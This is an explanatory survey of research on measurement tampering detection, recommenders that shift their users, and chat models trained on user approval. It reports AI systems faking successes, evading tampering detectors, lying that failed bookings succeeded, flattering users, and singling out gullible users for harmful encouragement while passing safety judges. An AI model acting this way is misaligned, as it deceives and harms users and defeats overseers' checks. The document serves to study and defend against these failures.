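Roger and colleagues think detecting measurement tampering may be feasible for concrete, short-term outcomes that people can measure in several ways. For example, it might catch an AI system that runs a power plant and resells electricity it has bought, or hacks the meters, instead of generating any power. They concede that the approach is much less useful for research whose value people can recognise only once it is finished. A reader of their LessWrong post, *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, thought this limitation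 applied to most important tasks, because nobody could build robust and redundant measurements for them. He had still found the benchmark useful, and was disappointed that the paper had only two citations at the time.

ARC had more general doubts. *Prizes for ELK proposals* reported that, for every training strategy ARC had considered, it could describe a model that would answer simple questions wrongly despite having the knowledge to answer them correctly. ARC was looking for a method that works in the worst case, and it acknowledged that such models might never arise in practice. *Core assumptions of ELK* adds that the project assumes people and the predictor have a similar concept of a diamond, useful to both for roughly the same reasons. A predictor that tracked individual atoms might never form that concept, so the reporter would have nothing simple to translate.

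Evidence from 2025 and 2026 doesn't settle the question. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested many anomaly detectors that use models' internal features. Some worked very well on particular tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks. They concluded that the methods might suit low-stakes uses but would probably need to improve before high-stakes use.

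One obstacle is identifying what counts as a separate mechanism inside a network. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), current methods can identify which features are active but not the mechanisms that produce them. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tries to avoid this problem by using influence functions, which estimate how far two examples depend on the same parameters. An output that depends on few of the same parameters as trusted examples may come from an unusual mechanism. The method still needs trusted examples on which people know the model behaves normally.

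*Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) uses causal diagrams to separate errors in a measurement from real changes in the process being measured. This distinction resembles the one between Θ and the state of the world in the gridworld model. But the paper's examples of measurement errors are broken sensors and misrecorded values, which have no tendency to evade a detector.

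There is also new evidence that asking a model isn't enough. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) altered the answers of 19 language models while the models were still writing them. Every model then assigned lower probabilities to the text that followed, so the alteration had registered internally. Yet the models almost never reported it, and when they did mention something odd, they attributed it to an innocent cause such as a typo or a joke. A model's internal activity can therefore contain information that its answers leave out. But lower probabilities show only that something was unexpected, and a real typo could have the same effect.

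### Training against the detector

Even an accurate detector could become less reliable once its output is used in training. Suppose 100 of a system's attempts are fake successes and a detector misses 4 of them. If the system is rewarded only for attempts that pass the detector, training discourages the 96 fakes that were caught and reinforces the other 4. If those 4 share a method, the system may learn to use it more often, and the detector's past error rate will no longer apply.

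The risk also depends on which model the detector reads. Roger and colleagues suggest turning the acting system into a measurement predictor or using a separate, smaller model. If the detector reads the acting system, further training may change how that system represents tampering, much as the gridworld agent's model swapped its two probabilities. A separate, frozen model avoids that problem, but the acting system may still find behaviour that the frozen model misjudges, as happened with the frozen reward model for Atari games.

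Roger and colleagues are less pessimistic about tampering that does little harm each time. They think overseers could tolerate some of it if the detector learned from its failures and training eventually drove the rate of tampering to zero. The detector needs examples to learn from, but a system penalised for conflicting measurements will produce few. They suggest having people create cases of partial tampering, or training a version of the system to tamper in an environment where it can do less damage.

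If a single action could be catastrophic, the detector would have to judge the plan before the system acts, because learning from the failure would come too late. Roger and colleagues warn that the detector would add little protection if its rare errors coincided with the system's attempts to take control. Their 2023 experiments used fixed examples and didn't test any of this. For future work, they proposed giving a reinforcement-learning agent an incentive to avoid actions that the detector would flag.

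## A recommender that changes the users it predicts

A recommender can raise its score by changing its users even when every measurement is true, so detecting false measurements would not help its designer. Suppose a news site scores its recommender on how accurately it predicts clicks. Half the readers click on political stories 90 percent of the time and the other half 50 percent of the time, so a recommender that always predicts a click is right 70 percent of the time. It could reach 90 percent by learning which political stories the second group likes. It could also reach 90 percent by showing that group so much politics that they leave, or so much that they come to click as often as the first group. The click log would be accurate in every case, because each click came from a person who wanted to read the story.

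Because the recommender itself causes them, driving readers away and changing their interests are both auto-induced distributional shifts. Krueger and colleagues distinguish two forms, where x is a user and y is what that user clicks:

- *Covariate shift* changes P(x), the mix of people who use the service. An outlet that publishes inflammatory stories may attract readers with extreme views and lose the moderates.
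- *Concept shift* changes P(y|x), what a given person clicks. People who have seen a false story once tend to find it more believable afterwards, and may then be more interested in similar stories.

Changing users isn't bad in itself. People install a collision alarm because it changes how they drive. Krueger and colleagues judge a shift by whether it serves the system's purpose, and a news recommender's purpose is to predict the interests of the readers it already has. They also don't want a recommender to keep its users' preferences fixed, since people change their minds for good reasons, such as new evidence. They would prefer a system with no incentive to change users' preferences or to keep them the same.

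### A bad guess that makes the next one easier

Krueger and colleagues built two "unit tests", small checks of a single property, to find out which training methods lead a learner to pursue such shifts. The tests are so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive its training reveals, so if it doesn't pursue the shift, lack of ability is an unlikely explanation.

In the prediction test, the learner guesses two random numbers, A and B, at every step. A has variance σ² and B has variance 1. Both have mean 0, so the best guess for each is 0, which is what the designer wants. But if the learner guesses more than 0.5 for B, A will be exactly 0 at the next step.

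Guessing c for a number with mean 0 and variance v gives an expected squared error of v + c². Guessing just above 0.5 for B therefore adds about 0.25 to the error at once, and removes σ² from the error on A one step later:

| Guess for B at every step | Error on A | Error on B | Total per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | σ² | 1 | 1 + σ² |
| Just above 0.5 | 0 after the first step | about 1.25 | about 1.25 |

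The bad guess reduces the learner's error in the long run when σ² exceeds 0.25. If σ² is 1, it lowers the error per step from 2 to about 1.25, and the learner's total error is already lower by the end of the second step.

Ordinary gradient descent passes this test. It adjusts the guess for B to reduce the current error on B, which always moves the guess towards 0. The effect on A comes a step later and doesn't influence the adjustment.

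### Stable and optimal predictors

Statisticians have a framework for predictions that change what they predict. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that charges a loan applicant more interest because it expects a default, and so makes the default more likely. They write D(θ) for the data that arise once people act on the predictions of a model with parameters θ. The model's *performative risk* is its average loss on the data it brings about:

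PR(θ) = E[loss(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if no other model would do better on the data this model brings about, and retraining a stable model on that data returns the same model.

In the prediction test, guessing 0 for both numbers is stable. It leaves A variable, and while A is variable no other guess does better. Guessing just above 0.5 for B isn't stable, because anyone who looked at the resulting data would conclude that 0 was a better guess for B. Yet it has the lower performative risk whenever σ² is above 0.25. (Strictly, there is no best guess, since one can always move a little closer to 0.5.)

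Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin whose bias depends on the prediction. Their formulas also fit a news site, here with invented numbers. Suppose one group of readers would click on a political story 60 percent of the time if the site had no influence on them. For every 10 points by which the site's prediction exceeds 50 percent, it shows them enough politics to raise their click rate by 2 points. (A second group mirrors them, with a 40 percent click rate that falls in the same way.)

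| Predictor | Predicted click rate | Actual click rate | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained before the site had any influence | 60% | 62% | 0.2360 |
| Stable | 62.5% | 62.5% | 0.2344 |
| Optimal | 66.7% | 63.3% | 0.2333 |

The optimal predictor exaggerates, and its predictions are off by more than three points. But the exaggeration moves readers further from an even chance of clicking, which makes their behaviour easier to predict, and here that gain outweighs the loss of accuracy.

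The stable predictor changes readers too. If the site starts by predicting 60 percent, it observes 62 percent and retrains, then observes 62.4, then 62.48, and settles at 62.5. Retraining only corrects the last error and never favours a prediction because of its effect on readers, but the readers still end up 2.5 points from where they began. The further change, from 62.5 to 63.3 percent, happens only if something selects predictions for their consequences.

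This can separate shifts that merely occur from shifts a system was optimised to cause, but it is hard to apply from inside a service. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) notes that the data a stable predictor induces cannot refute its optimality. A site that checked the stable predictor against its logs would find perfect calibration and no sign that readers had once clicked less. To learn how another model would have done, the site would generally have to deploy it.

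Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable point if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) and small changes to the model cause sufficiently small changes in the data. Under related conditions, stable and optimal models are close together. Without such conditions they can be far apart, and *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs problems whose only stable model has the highest performative risk of any model. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that the data often change abruptly when someone acts on a prediction only if it exceeds a threshold, in which case there may be no stable model.

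Researchers in the two literatures disagree about what to aim for. According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), whoever deploys a model usually wants the optimal one but often settles for a stable one because it is easier to find and certify. In Krueger and colleagues' test, the optimal predictor improves its score in an unintended way, by changing its later inputs. Which view is right depends on the kind of change the model causes. A collision alarm should take its effect on drivers into account, but a news recommender probably shouldn't try to make its readers more predictable.

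### Why training for immediate reward gave no guarantee

An obvious safeguard is myopic training, which ignores later scores, and the second unit test checks whether it works. It is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting raises the agent's reward by 0.5 now and lowers it by 1 at the next step, regardless of its previous action. An agent that always defects averages −0.5 per step, and one that always cooperates averages 0. Cooperating here means accepting a lower reward now to get a better state later. A recommender might do the same by showing a reader something unwelcome today to make tomorrow's clicks easier to predict. A myopic agent has no reason to do this, so it should defect. It fails the test if it mostly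 cooperates, because cooperation is the unwanted behavior here, despite its name.

Myopic agents trained in the ordinary way nearly always defected. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common way of tuning a learner's settings. It runs many learners in parallel and regularly overwrites the worst-scoring fifth with copies from the best-scoring fifth. Each learner was still myopic and the rewards were the same, but in large populations many learners cooperated. The prediction test produced similar failures. More frequent copying made failure more likely, because it gave selection more chances to act.

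Part of the explanation is that selection has a longer time horizon than the learners do. A learner that has been cooperating reaches the end of an interval in a good state and tends to outscore one that has been defecting. To check this, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer loop of reinforcement learning that maximised total reward over each interval. The agents again cooperated, but only when the interval was longer than one step.

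Population-based training caused failures even with an interval of one step, when selection could not take later rewards into account. In Krueger and colleagues' worked example, five learners are cooperating and one switches to defecting. The defector scores 0.5, the best in the group, so selection copies it. One step later it scores −0.5, the worst, and selection overwrites it. Selection does not track whether the defection caused the later loss. Learners that are currently defecting tend to be in bad states, and that correlation is enough to keep cooperation going.

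Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value, can fail for the same reason even without an outer loop. If the previous move were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, defecting would earn an average of 0 and cooperating −0.5, so the agent would defect. But an agent mostly repeats whichever move it currently prefers, so most of its defections follow other defections and earn −0.5, while most of its cooperations follow cooperation and earn 0. The two estimates end up close together, and the agent may go on cooperating.

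In the main Q-learning experiment, 3 of 5 agents cooperated 80 to 90 percent of the time. This overstates the problem, because only 10 of 30 did so in a larger set of runs, and every run began with an artificial memory of a bad defection and a favourable starting state. Without this kind of start, the agents always learned to defect. Failures did persist in runs of 50,000 steps. The Q-learning result therefore proves that myopic training can fail by itself, but is weak evidence that it often does. The outer-loop failures matter more in practice, since engineers routinely choose between versions of a system by how well each scored after running for a while.

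A discount rate of zero restricts only what one update rule takes into account. Other processes that select among learners remain unrestricted, and an agent's current actions can still be correlated with the state its habits have put it in.

### Rotating the learners

Krueger and colleagues' remedy is *context swapping*. They run several learners in as many copies of the environment and move each learner to the next copy after every step. A learner that cooperates now leaves a good state for the learner that replaces it, while its own next reward depends on what another learner did. Selection is therefore unlikely to favour cooperation, because the benefit goes to a competing learner.

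This brought the results of both unit tests close to those without an outer loop, and no Q-learning agent cooperated most of the time. It was less effective in the smallest populations. With 10 learners and copying after every step, cooperation still occurred up to 20 percent of the time.

The method assumes that the copies don't influence one another and stay similar enough for one policy to work in all of them. The unit tests meet both conditions because their state is a single bit that the next move resets, but the conditions are harder to meet with an audience.

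### A simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues tried the same methods on a simulated news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. Each step runs as follows:

1. A user arrives. Types that are more loyal to the site arrive more often.
2. A small neural network predicts what the user will click and chooses the top article accordingly.
3. The user clicks on an article according to their interests.
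4. That type's loyalty changes in proportion to its interest in the top article, and its interest in the topic of that article always rises.

The last step builds both kinds of shift into the simulation, so the recommender is bound to change its users. The experiment tests whether an outer loop makes it change them more. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with population-based training as the outer loop, which selected among 20 recommenders by accuracy every ten steps, and 20 trials without it.

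With the outer loop, the recommenders became accurate sooner. The mix of users and their interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, one type of user typically made up the whole audience.

A recommender that learns faster might change its users faster for that reason alone, so Krueger and colleagues also compared recommenders at the same accuracy. Those with the outer loop caused less shift than the others below 60 percent accuracy, and more shift only above it. Krueger and colleagues take this to mean that only fairly strong recommenders could exploit the incentive that the outer loop had revealed. If so, a trial of a weak recommender could make an outer loop look harmless, or even helpful, and the result would reverse as the recommender improved. But accuracy is an awkward measure of strength in this comparison. An audience that has narrowed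 to one type is easier to predict, so some recommenders may have passed 60 percent partly because of the shift.

Context swapping had no significant effect on the rate or extent of the shift under population-based training, and without population-based training it mainly hampered learning. The copies of the site started with the same users, but the users of each copy then changed in different ways, so a recommender that moved to a new copy had to make different predictions. Krueger and colleagues concluded that context swapping doesn't suit this setting.

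The paper calls its simulation "an extremely crude representation of reality". The results held only when the user types began in roughly equal numbers and the audience changed faster than individual interests did.

Later simulations studied recommenders designed to plan ahead. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) compared a recommender trained for long-term engagement with a myopic one. The long-term recommender made the preferences of a whole group of simulated users converge on one spot, and the myopic one did so to a lesser degree. With random recommendations, the users' preferences stayed more spread out and drifted in the opposite direction. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) similarly found that a standard Q-learning recommender could learn to shift its simulated users'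 preferences. In both studies, the researchers wrote the rules for how users change, so the results show what a recommender would learn if real people changed that way.

### Evidence from real platforms

Large services now train recommenders for delayed rewards. *RecoMind* (2025) describes a test on 40 million users of a video service, in which a policy trained by reinforcement learning replaced one that looked only one step ahead. The number of videos watched for at least ten seconds rose by 15.81 percent. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports much smaller gains on the Chinese video service Kuaishou, including 0.131 percent more watch time and 0.021 percent higher weekly retention. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes podcast recommendations that are designed to increase long-term listening and reach hundreds of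 millions of people.

So the condition under which the simulated recommenders learned to change people is common in practice. But we can't tell from these engagement figures whether it has the same result, because watch time rises both when a service finds better videos for people and when it changes what they like. A longer horizon also doesn't imply bad intent, since a designer may adopt one to stop a service from pursuing low-value clicks.

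Evidence that ranking changes who uses a service is fairly strong. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) reports an experiment with 8 million users of an Indian video platform similar to TikTok, 2 million of whom received randomly chosen posts instead of a personalised feed. Over a month, those 2 million spent 35 percent less time on the platform and saw 27 percent fewer toxic posts (in this study, posts that attack minorities). The people who had previously seen the most toxic content cut back the most, viewing 23 percent fewer posts in total, and they reported spending more time on other platforms. This implies that the personalised feed had been keeping them on the platform.

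A survey of over 8,000 participants found that random feeds had no detectable effect on users' political attitudes, and it was precise enough to rule out a change of 5 percentage points. Users with random feeds were also 18 percent more likely to share a toxic post when they came across one. Kalra concludes that online behaviour depends mainly on people's existing tastes. The survey is better evidence for this than the estimate that a 1 percent cut in exposure reduces toxic sharing by only 0.16 percent, because that estimate comes from a model that assumes preferences are fixed.

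Even so, the survey measured what happens when personalisation stops. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) show why this matters in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In 2023 they paid active American users of X to use either its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people finished the study. Switching the algorithm on for people who had been using the chronological feed moved their views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations, but switching it off had no measurable effect on people who had already been using it. Party allegiance and hostility towards the other party did not change significantly in either group.

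Gauthier and colleagues trace part of this asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed users more posts by conservative activists, and some users followed those activists and kept seeing their posts after it was switched off. Gauthier and colleagues think this helps explain why an earlier study of Facebook and Instagram, which also switched the algorithm off, found no political effects. Lasting effects of the algorithm could also weaken Kalra's conclusion, though less directly. Users of the Indian platform rarely follow one another, so followed accounts can't have preserved an earlier effect, but a lasting change in the users themselves could have.

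The asymmetry may also reflect differences between the people who started on each feed. Only 24 percent of the participants on X had been using the chronological feed, which they had to choose actively. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other measured differences, but these users may have differed from the rest in ways the survey missed.

Other experiments on attitudes have had mixed results. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Liu, Hu and colleagues built a site that resembled YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 people. More slanted recommendations changed which videos people watched but had no detectable polarising effect on their attitudes. The sessions lasted only 15 to 30 minutes, however, and the researchers say they can't rule out effects from longer exposure. For *Reranking partisan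 animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues moved hostile political posts up or down in the X feeds of 1,256 people. After ten days, this had changed how they felt about the other party. The intervention targeted hostile posts directly, which may be why it affected these feelings when X's own algorithm did not. Altogether, ranking can modestly change what some people think on some platforms.

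A recommender's data can also shift without much change in anyone's tastes. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that tried to get people to go to bed by boosting videos between 1 and 5 a.m. in which celebrities told viewers to rest. Late-night use instead rose by 14.75 percent, and total use by 2.18 percent. Use remained higher for weeks after the campaign ended.

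Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had underestimated how much some users liked celebrities. It rarely showed them celebrity videos, so it collected little evidence that might have corrected the estimate. The campaign supplied that evidence, and the recommender then showed them more celebrity content. On this account, the old recommender was stuck at something like a stable point, because the data it collected did not lead it to change its estimates. Viewing records can't fully rule out that a week of celebrity videos created some of the interest, but the researchers found differences between users that fit discovery of an existing interest better than persuasion or novelty.

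None of these experiments shows that a platform's recommender learned to change people *because* the change would raise its score. The shift that Luo and colleagues reported began with a campaign meant to reduce use. X's algorithm favoured posts with far more likes and comments, and the conservative tilt may be a by-product of that or of the company's choices. Kalra's result shows which people a personalised feed retains, but a feed that only matched posts to existing tastes would retain them too. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. The later experiments measure influence but do not show whether training selected for it.

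Finding out would require an experiment in which a platform randomly gives people either a recommender trained for long-term engagement or a myopic one, then surveys their interests outside the service. *RecoMind* reports a test of nearly this comparison, but the outcomes it reports are measures of engagement. The experiment should probably begin with new users, since Gauthier and colleagues' results suggest that existing users may already be affected by the old algorithm. It would also need a strong recommender if the 60 percent threshold in the simulated news site has any real counterpart.

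## Chat models trained on the approval of users they can influence

A recommender can only choose what to show people, while a chat model writes to them directly and often has information about them. Companies have good reasons to train chat models on users' reactions, such as thumbs-up ratings, because the data cost almost nothing to collect and show what customers like. A designer who does this assumes that people approve of replies that serve them well.

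Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when some users break this assumption. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and had it talk to simulated users in four settings:

- *Therapy talk*: a user describes a problem, such as drinking or gambling, and wants approval for giving in to it.
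- *Booking assistance*: a user asks for a flight, a hotel room, a restaurant table or an event ticket. The booking tool returns an error, which the user can't see.
- *Action advice*: a user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who go ahead have a good experience, which can raise their rating later in the conversation.
- *Political questions*: a user asks about a political issue in a way that reveals their own opinion.

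### Training on simulated ratings

Another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote about 128,000 opening situations. A further model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. Training then repeated a loop:

1. The chat model talks with a batch of users, for one or two turns depending on the setting.
2. The highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.
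3. An update makes replies like those in the thumbs-up group more likely and replies like those in the thumbs-down group less likely.
4. The updated model talks with new users.

The update used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which learns from individual examples labeled good or bad. It therefore doesn't need the paired comparisons used in ordinary RLHF, which users rarely provide.

The original model rarely behaved harmfully, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. In one conversation, when a pharmacist with a lottery addiction was thinking of selling her pharmacy's medicine to pay for tickets, the trained model called the plan clever and advised her to keep the inventory in order so nobody would notice. The booking assistant claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, questioned whether the user should travel at all, or acted as if it had never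 tried to book. When advising users on whether to take a harmful action, the model left out the risks, and many more users took the action. It also learned to agree with extreme political views. Harmful behaviour also increased in Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

Only some of these behaviours change a later reward input. In therapy talk and political questions, the conversation ends after one reply, and the model tells users what they already want to hear. The false booking claims work because the user sees only part of what happened, like the people who judged the robot hand. Action advice is closest to the recommender's case, because the model's reply affects what the user does, which affects a later rating. Williams and colleagues call all these behaviours "feedback gaming" and prefer to reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes to people, such as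 to their values.

### Targeting 2 percent of users

In these first experiments, every simulated user rewarded harmful replies, which is particularly unrealistic for therapy talk, where many real people would value a hard truth. Williams and colleagues therefore mixed "gameable" users, who approved of harmful encouragement, with users who didn't. The model could read a short profile of each user, which described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while treating everyone else appropriately.

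The other 98 percent of users don't prevent this, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a harmful reply raises a gameable user's rating by 3 points and lowers anyone else's by 3. If a model sent such replies to everyone, its average rating would fall by 2.88 points. If it sent them only to the gameable 2 percent, the average would rise by 0.06. The gain is small, but no low ratings offset it, because the users who would object never see a harmful reply.

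The model can learn to single out gameable users even when their profiles don't describe them as gullible. In follow-up experiments, half the users were gameable. In one experiment, the profiles differed only in favourite colour, which was red for gameable users and blue for the rest. The model learned this cue faster than it had learned the descriptions of gullibility, perhaps because its safety training made it more careful with people it knew to be gullible. In another, both kinds of user began with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only by talking to them. It made more mistakes, but 75 percent of its conversations with gameable users were harmful, compared with 20 percent of those with other users.

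Standard tests did little to reveal the harmful behavior. The model trained with users of whom 2 percent were gameable scored about the same as the original on two tests for sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users to please them) and one for toxic language. General tests are unlikely to contain the cues that trigger the harmful replies.

### Adding safety data or a judge

Williams and colleagues mixed existing safety-training data into every round. These data did little to reduce harmful behaviour in therapy talk, even when they made up to 75 percent of the total. The model's scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests did improve, so a developer who relied on those tests might have thought the problem was solved.

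The other remedy used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to remove harmful conversations before training. The researchers gave the judge a general instruction in one version, a list of principles in another and a five-point scale of harm in a third. In a fourth, they used the conversations it rejected as negative examples. The judges often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every case.

In therapy talk and political questions, the conversations that passed the judge were much less harmful than average, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from these borderline cases. In booking assistance, the model stopped claiming that bookings had succeeded and learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to notice. The judge had access to the failed booking, and its instructions gave hiding an error as an example of deception, yet it passed many of these conversations.

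### What simulated users can establish

The simulated users followed rules that the researchers wrote. The booking tool always failed, and in the action-advice setting the harmful choice always led to a good experience. Williams and colleagues concede that this is unrealistic. They wanted to show that manipulation can emerge, not to estimate how often it would, and they argue that it can emerge even if only a small minority of real people give this kind of feedback. That argument depends heavily on the 2 percent result, which comes only from the therapy-talk setting, where a language model played the gullible users.

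They did not run the experiment on real people because it would have been costly and possibly unethical. They cite Wen and colleagues' study of misleading answers as evidence from real people. That study is weaker support than it seemed in 2024, because Chandna and colleagues later found that passages were missing from its training data. Its evaluators were also paid annotators rather than users with something at stake.

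The experiments also provide little evidence about slow changes in people. Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training became too unstable to increase the harm beyond what one or two steps had produced. A better training method might have produced more effective manipulation, so the results may understate the risk in this respect.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

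On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, and began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed the model's memory and the freshness of its data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. User ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because people sometimes prefer agreeable replies. OpenAI didn't report an experiment isolating the effect of the ratings, so their exact contribution is unknown.

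Users' approval also influenced the decision to release the model. A small group of users tried it before launch and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no pre-release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the positive signals from users. It later described this as "the wrong call". Because the trial and the new reward both relied on what users liked, the trial was poorly suited to catching a model that had become too eager to please.

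This case is evidence that rewarding approval can encourage flattery, but not that the model changed how people rated it later. The ratings used in training predated the update, and users' existing taste for flattery would explain everything OpenAI described. To influence later ratings, the flattery would have had to make people less satisfied with honest replies. OpenAI could then have trained the model further on those changed ratings. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and reported no measurement of such a change.

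OpenAI's shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, comes closer to this possibility. It attributes the sycophancy to focusing too much on short-term feedback and not fully accounting for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time. But that explanation could equally describe users who enjoy flattery at first and then tire of it.

### Heart reactions on Meta's chatbot

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides more detailed evidence from real users. At Meta, the researchers trained a reward model to predict when Meta AI chatbot users would react to a message with a heart. They then trained a version of Llama 3 on these predictions, alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, they randomly assigned users to one of three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

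| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in heart reactions | Replies containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | 0.72% | Baseline |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The model trained with the highest weight on hearts learned to end conversations unnecessarily, sometimes saying goodbye on every turn. Both heart-trained models also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Hearts partly reflected whether a conversation was ending, but the designers had treated them as judgements of the reply.

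The reward model sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals, because users rarely reward a chatbot for refusing a request. Real feedback therefore has some of the bias that Williams and colleagues gave their simulated users. It is also much sparser, since only about 0.1 percent of messages received a heart. A million messages would bring in about 1,000 hearts, and if 2 percent of users were gameable and reacted as often as everyone else, about 20 of those hearts would come from them. Simulated users rated every reply, which makes a small group's preferences much easier to learn. A large company could make up for sparse feedback by collecting more messages.

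Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The test can't show whether the chatbot changed these users or gave them the warmer tone they already liked. To find out, Han and colleagues would have had to switch all three groups to the same model afterwards and compare their reactions.

### When the user's preferences change

If a chat model does change what its users want, the designer has to decide which of their preferences should count. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give this problem a formal model, the Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process. Its reward function, R_θ, isn't fixed but depends on the user's cognitive state, θ, which includes any preferences, beliefs and moods that affect their judgement. An action can change both the state of the world and θ:

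(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁) ~ T(sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)

Suppose a novelist shows an assistant two chapters, one after the other. The assistant can write a careful critique, which takes all its ability, or supply praise, which takes almost none. At first the novelist rates a critique at 5 and praise at 2. After any reply that consists of praise, the novelist comes to depend on it, and from then on rates praise at 9 and a critique at 1. The score for the two replies depends on which preferences we use:

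| Replies | Initial preferences | Current preferences at each step | Final preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critique, critique | 5 + 5 = 10 | 5 + 5 = 10 | 5 + 5 = 10 |
| Critique, praise | 5 + 2 = 7 | 5 + 2 = 7 | 1 + 9 = 10 |
| Praise, critique | 2 + 5 = 7 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 9 + 1 = 10 |
| Praise, praise | 2 + 2 = 4 | 2 + 9 = 11 | 9 + 9 = 18 |

Critiquing both chapters is best by the novelist's initial preferences. But if the company added up the ratings as they arrived, praising both chapters would score 11 and critiquing both would score 10. If it instead asked the novelist to rate both replies at the end, praise would score 18 and critique would still score 10.

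Whether praise earns more than critiques also depends on the number of steps. If the changed novelist rated praise at only 7, praising two chapters would earn 9 in current ratings, less than the 10 for critiques. With a third chapter, praise would earn 16 and critiques 15. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for users with two possible reward functions and a change that can't be undone. If the changed user gives a higher average reward in the long run than the unchanged user ever could, a system that maximises current ratings will change the user once it plans far enough ahead.

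This complicates one of OpenAI's remedies, giving more weight to long-term satisfaction. If people tire of flattery, a longer horizon helps because their later disappointment lowers flattery's score. Carroll and colleagues cite YouTube, which explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But if people come to depend on flattery, as the novelist does, a longer horizon increases the reward for flattering them.

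### Eight ways to choose whose preferences count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, each a different account of what it means to serve a user whose preferences can change. Some refer to what would happen if the system did nothing.

| Objective | How it scores the system's actions | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the user's preferences at each step | Favours making users easier to please |
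| Final reward | By the user's preferences at the end | Ignores any earlier objection to being changed |
| Initial reward | By the user's preferences at the start | Can hold users to views they would have outgrown |
| Natural shifts reward | By the preferences the user would have had without the system | Gives no credit for helping users improve on those preferences |
| Constrained real-time reward | By current preferences, but the system may not alter how they develop | May permit little beyond doing nothing |
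| Myopic reward | By current preferences, counting only the immediate reward | Allows influence that pays off at once, such as clickbait |
| Privileged reward | By one set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Requires the designer to know which set that is |
| ParetoUD | By every set of preferences the user could come to have; none may rate the result worse than doing nothing | Often permits only doing nothing |

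(UD stands for "unambiguous desirability". Among the policies that pass this test, ParetoUD picks one that no other improves on for some preferences without doing worse by others.)

If the novelist's assistant writes critiques by default, a critique counts as doing nothing. The real-time and final objectives then lead it to praise both chapters, and privileged reward does so only if the designer chooses the changed preferences. Under the other five objectives, it keeps writing critiques, which seems to count in their favor.

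The same numbers can describe a student using a tutoring system. The student at first rates getting the finished answer at 5 and having to work through a problem at 2. After working through one, the student rates working through problems at 9 and getting finished answers at 1. If the system gives answers by default, the five objectives that protected the novelist make it give the answer both times. Real-time and final reward, which led to flattering the novelist, lead it to teach.

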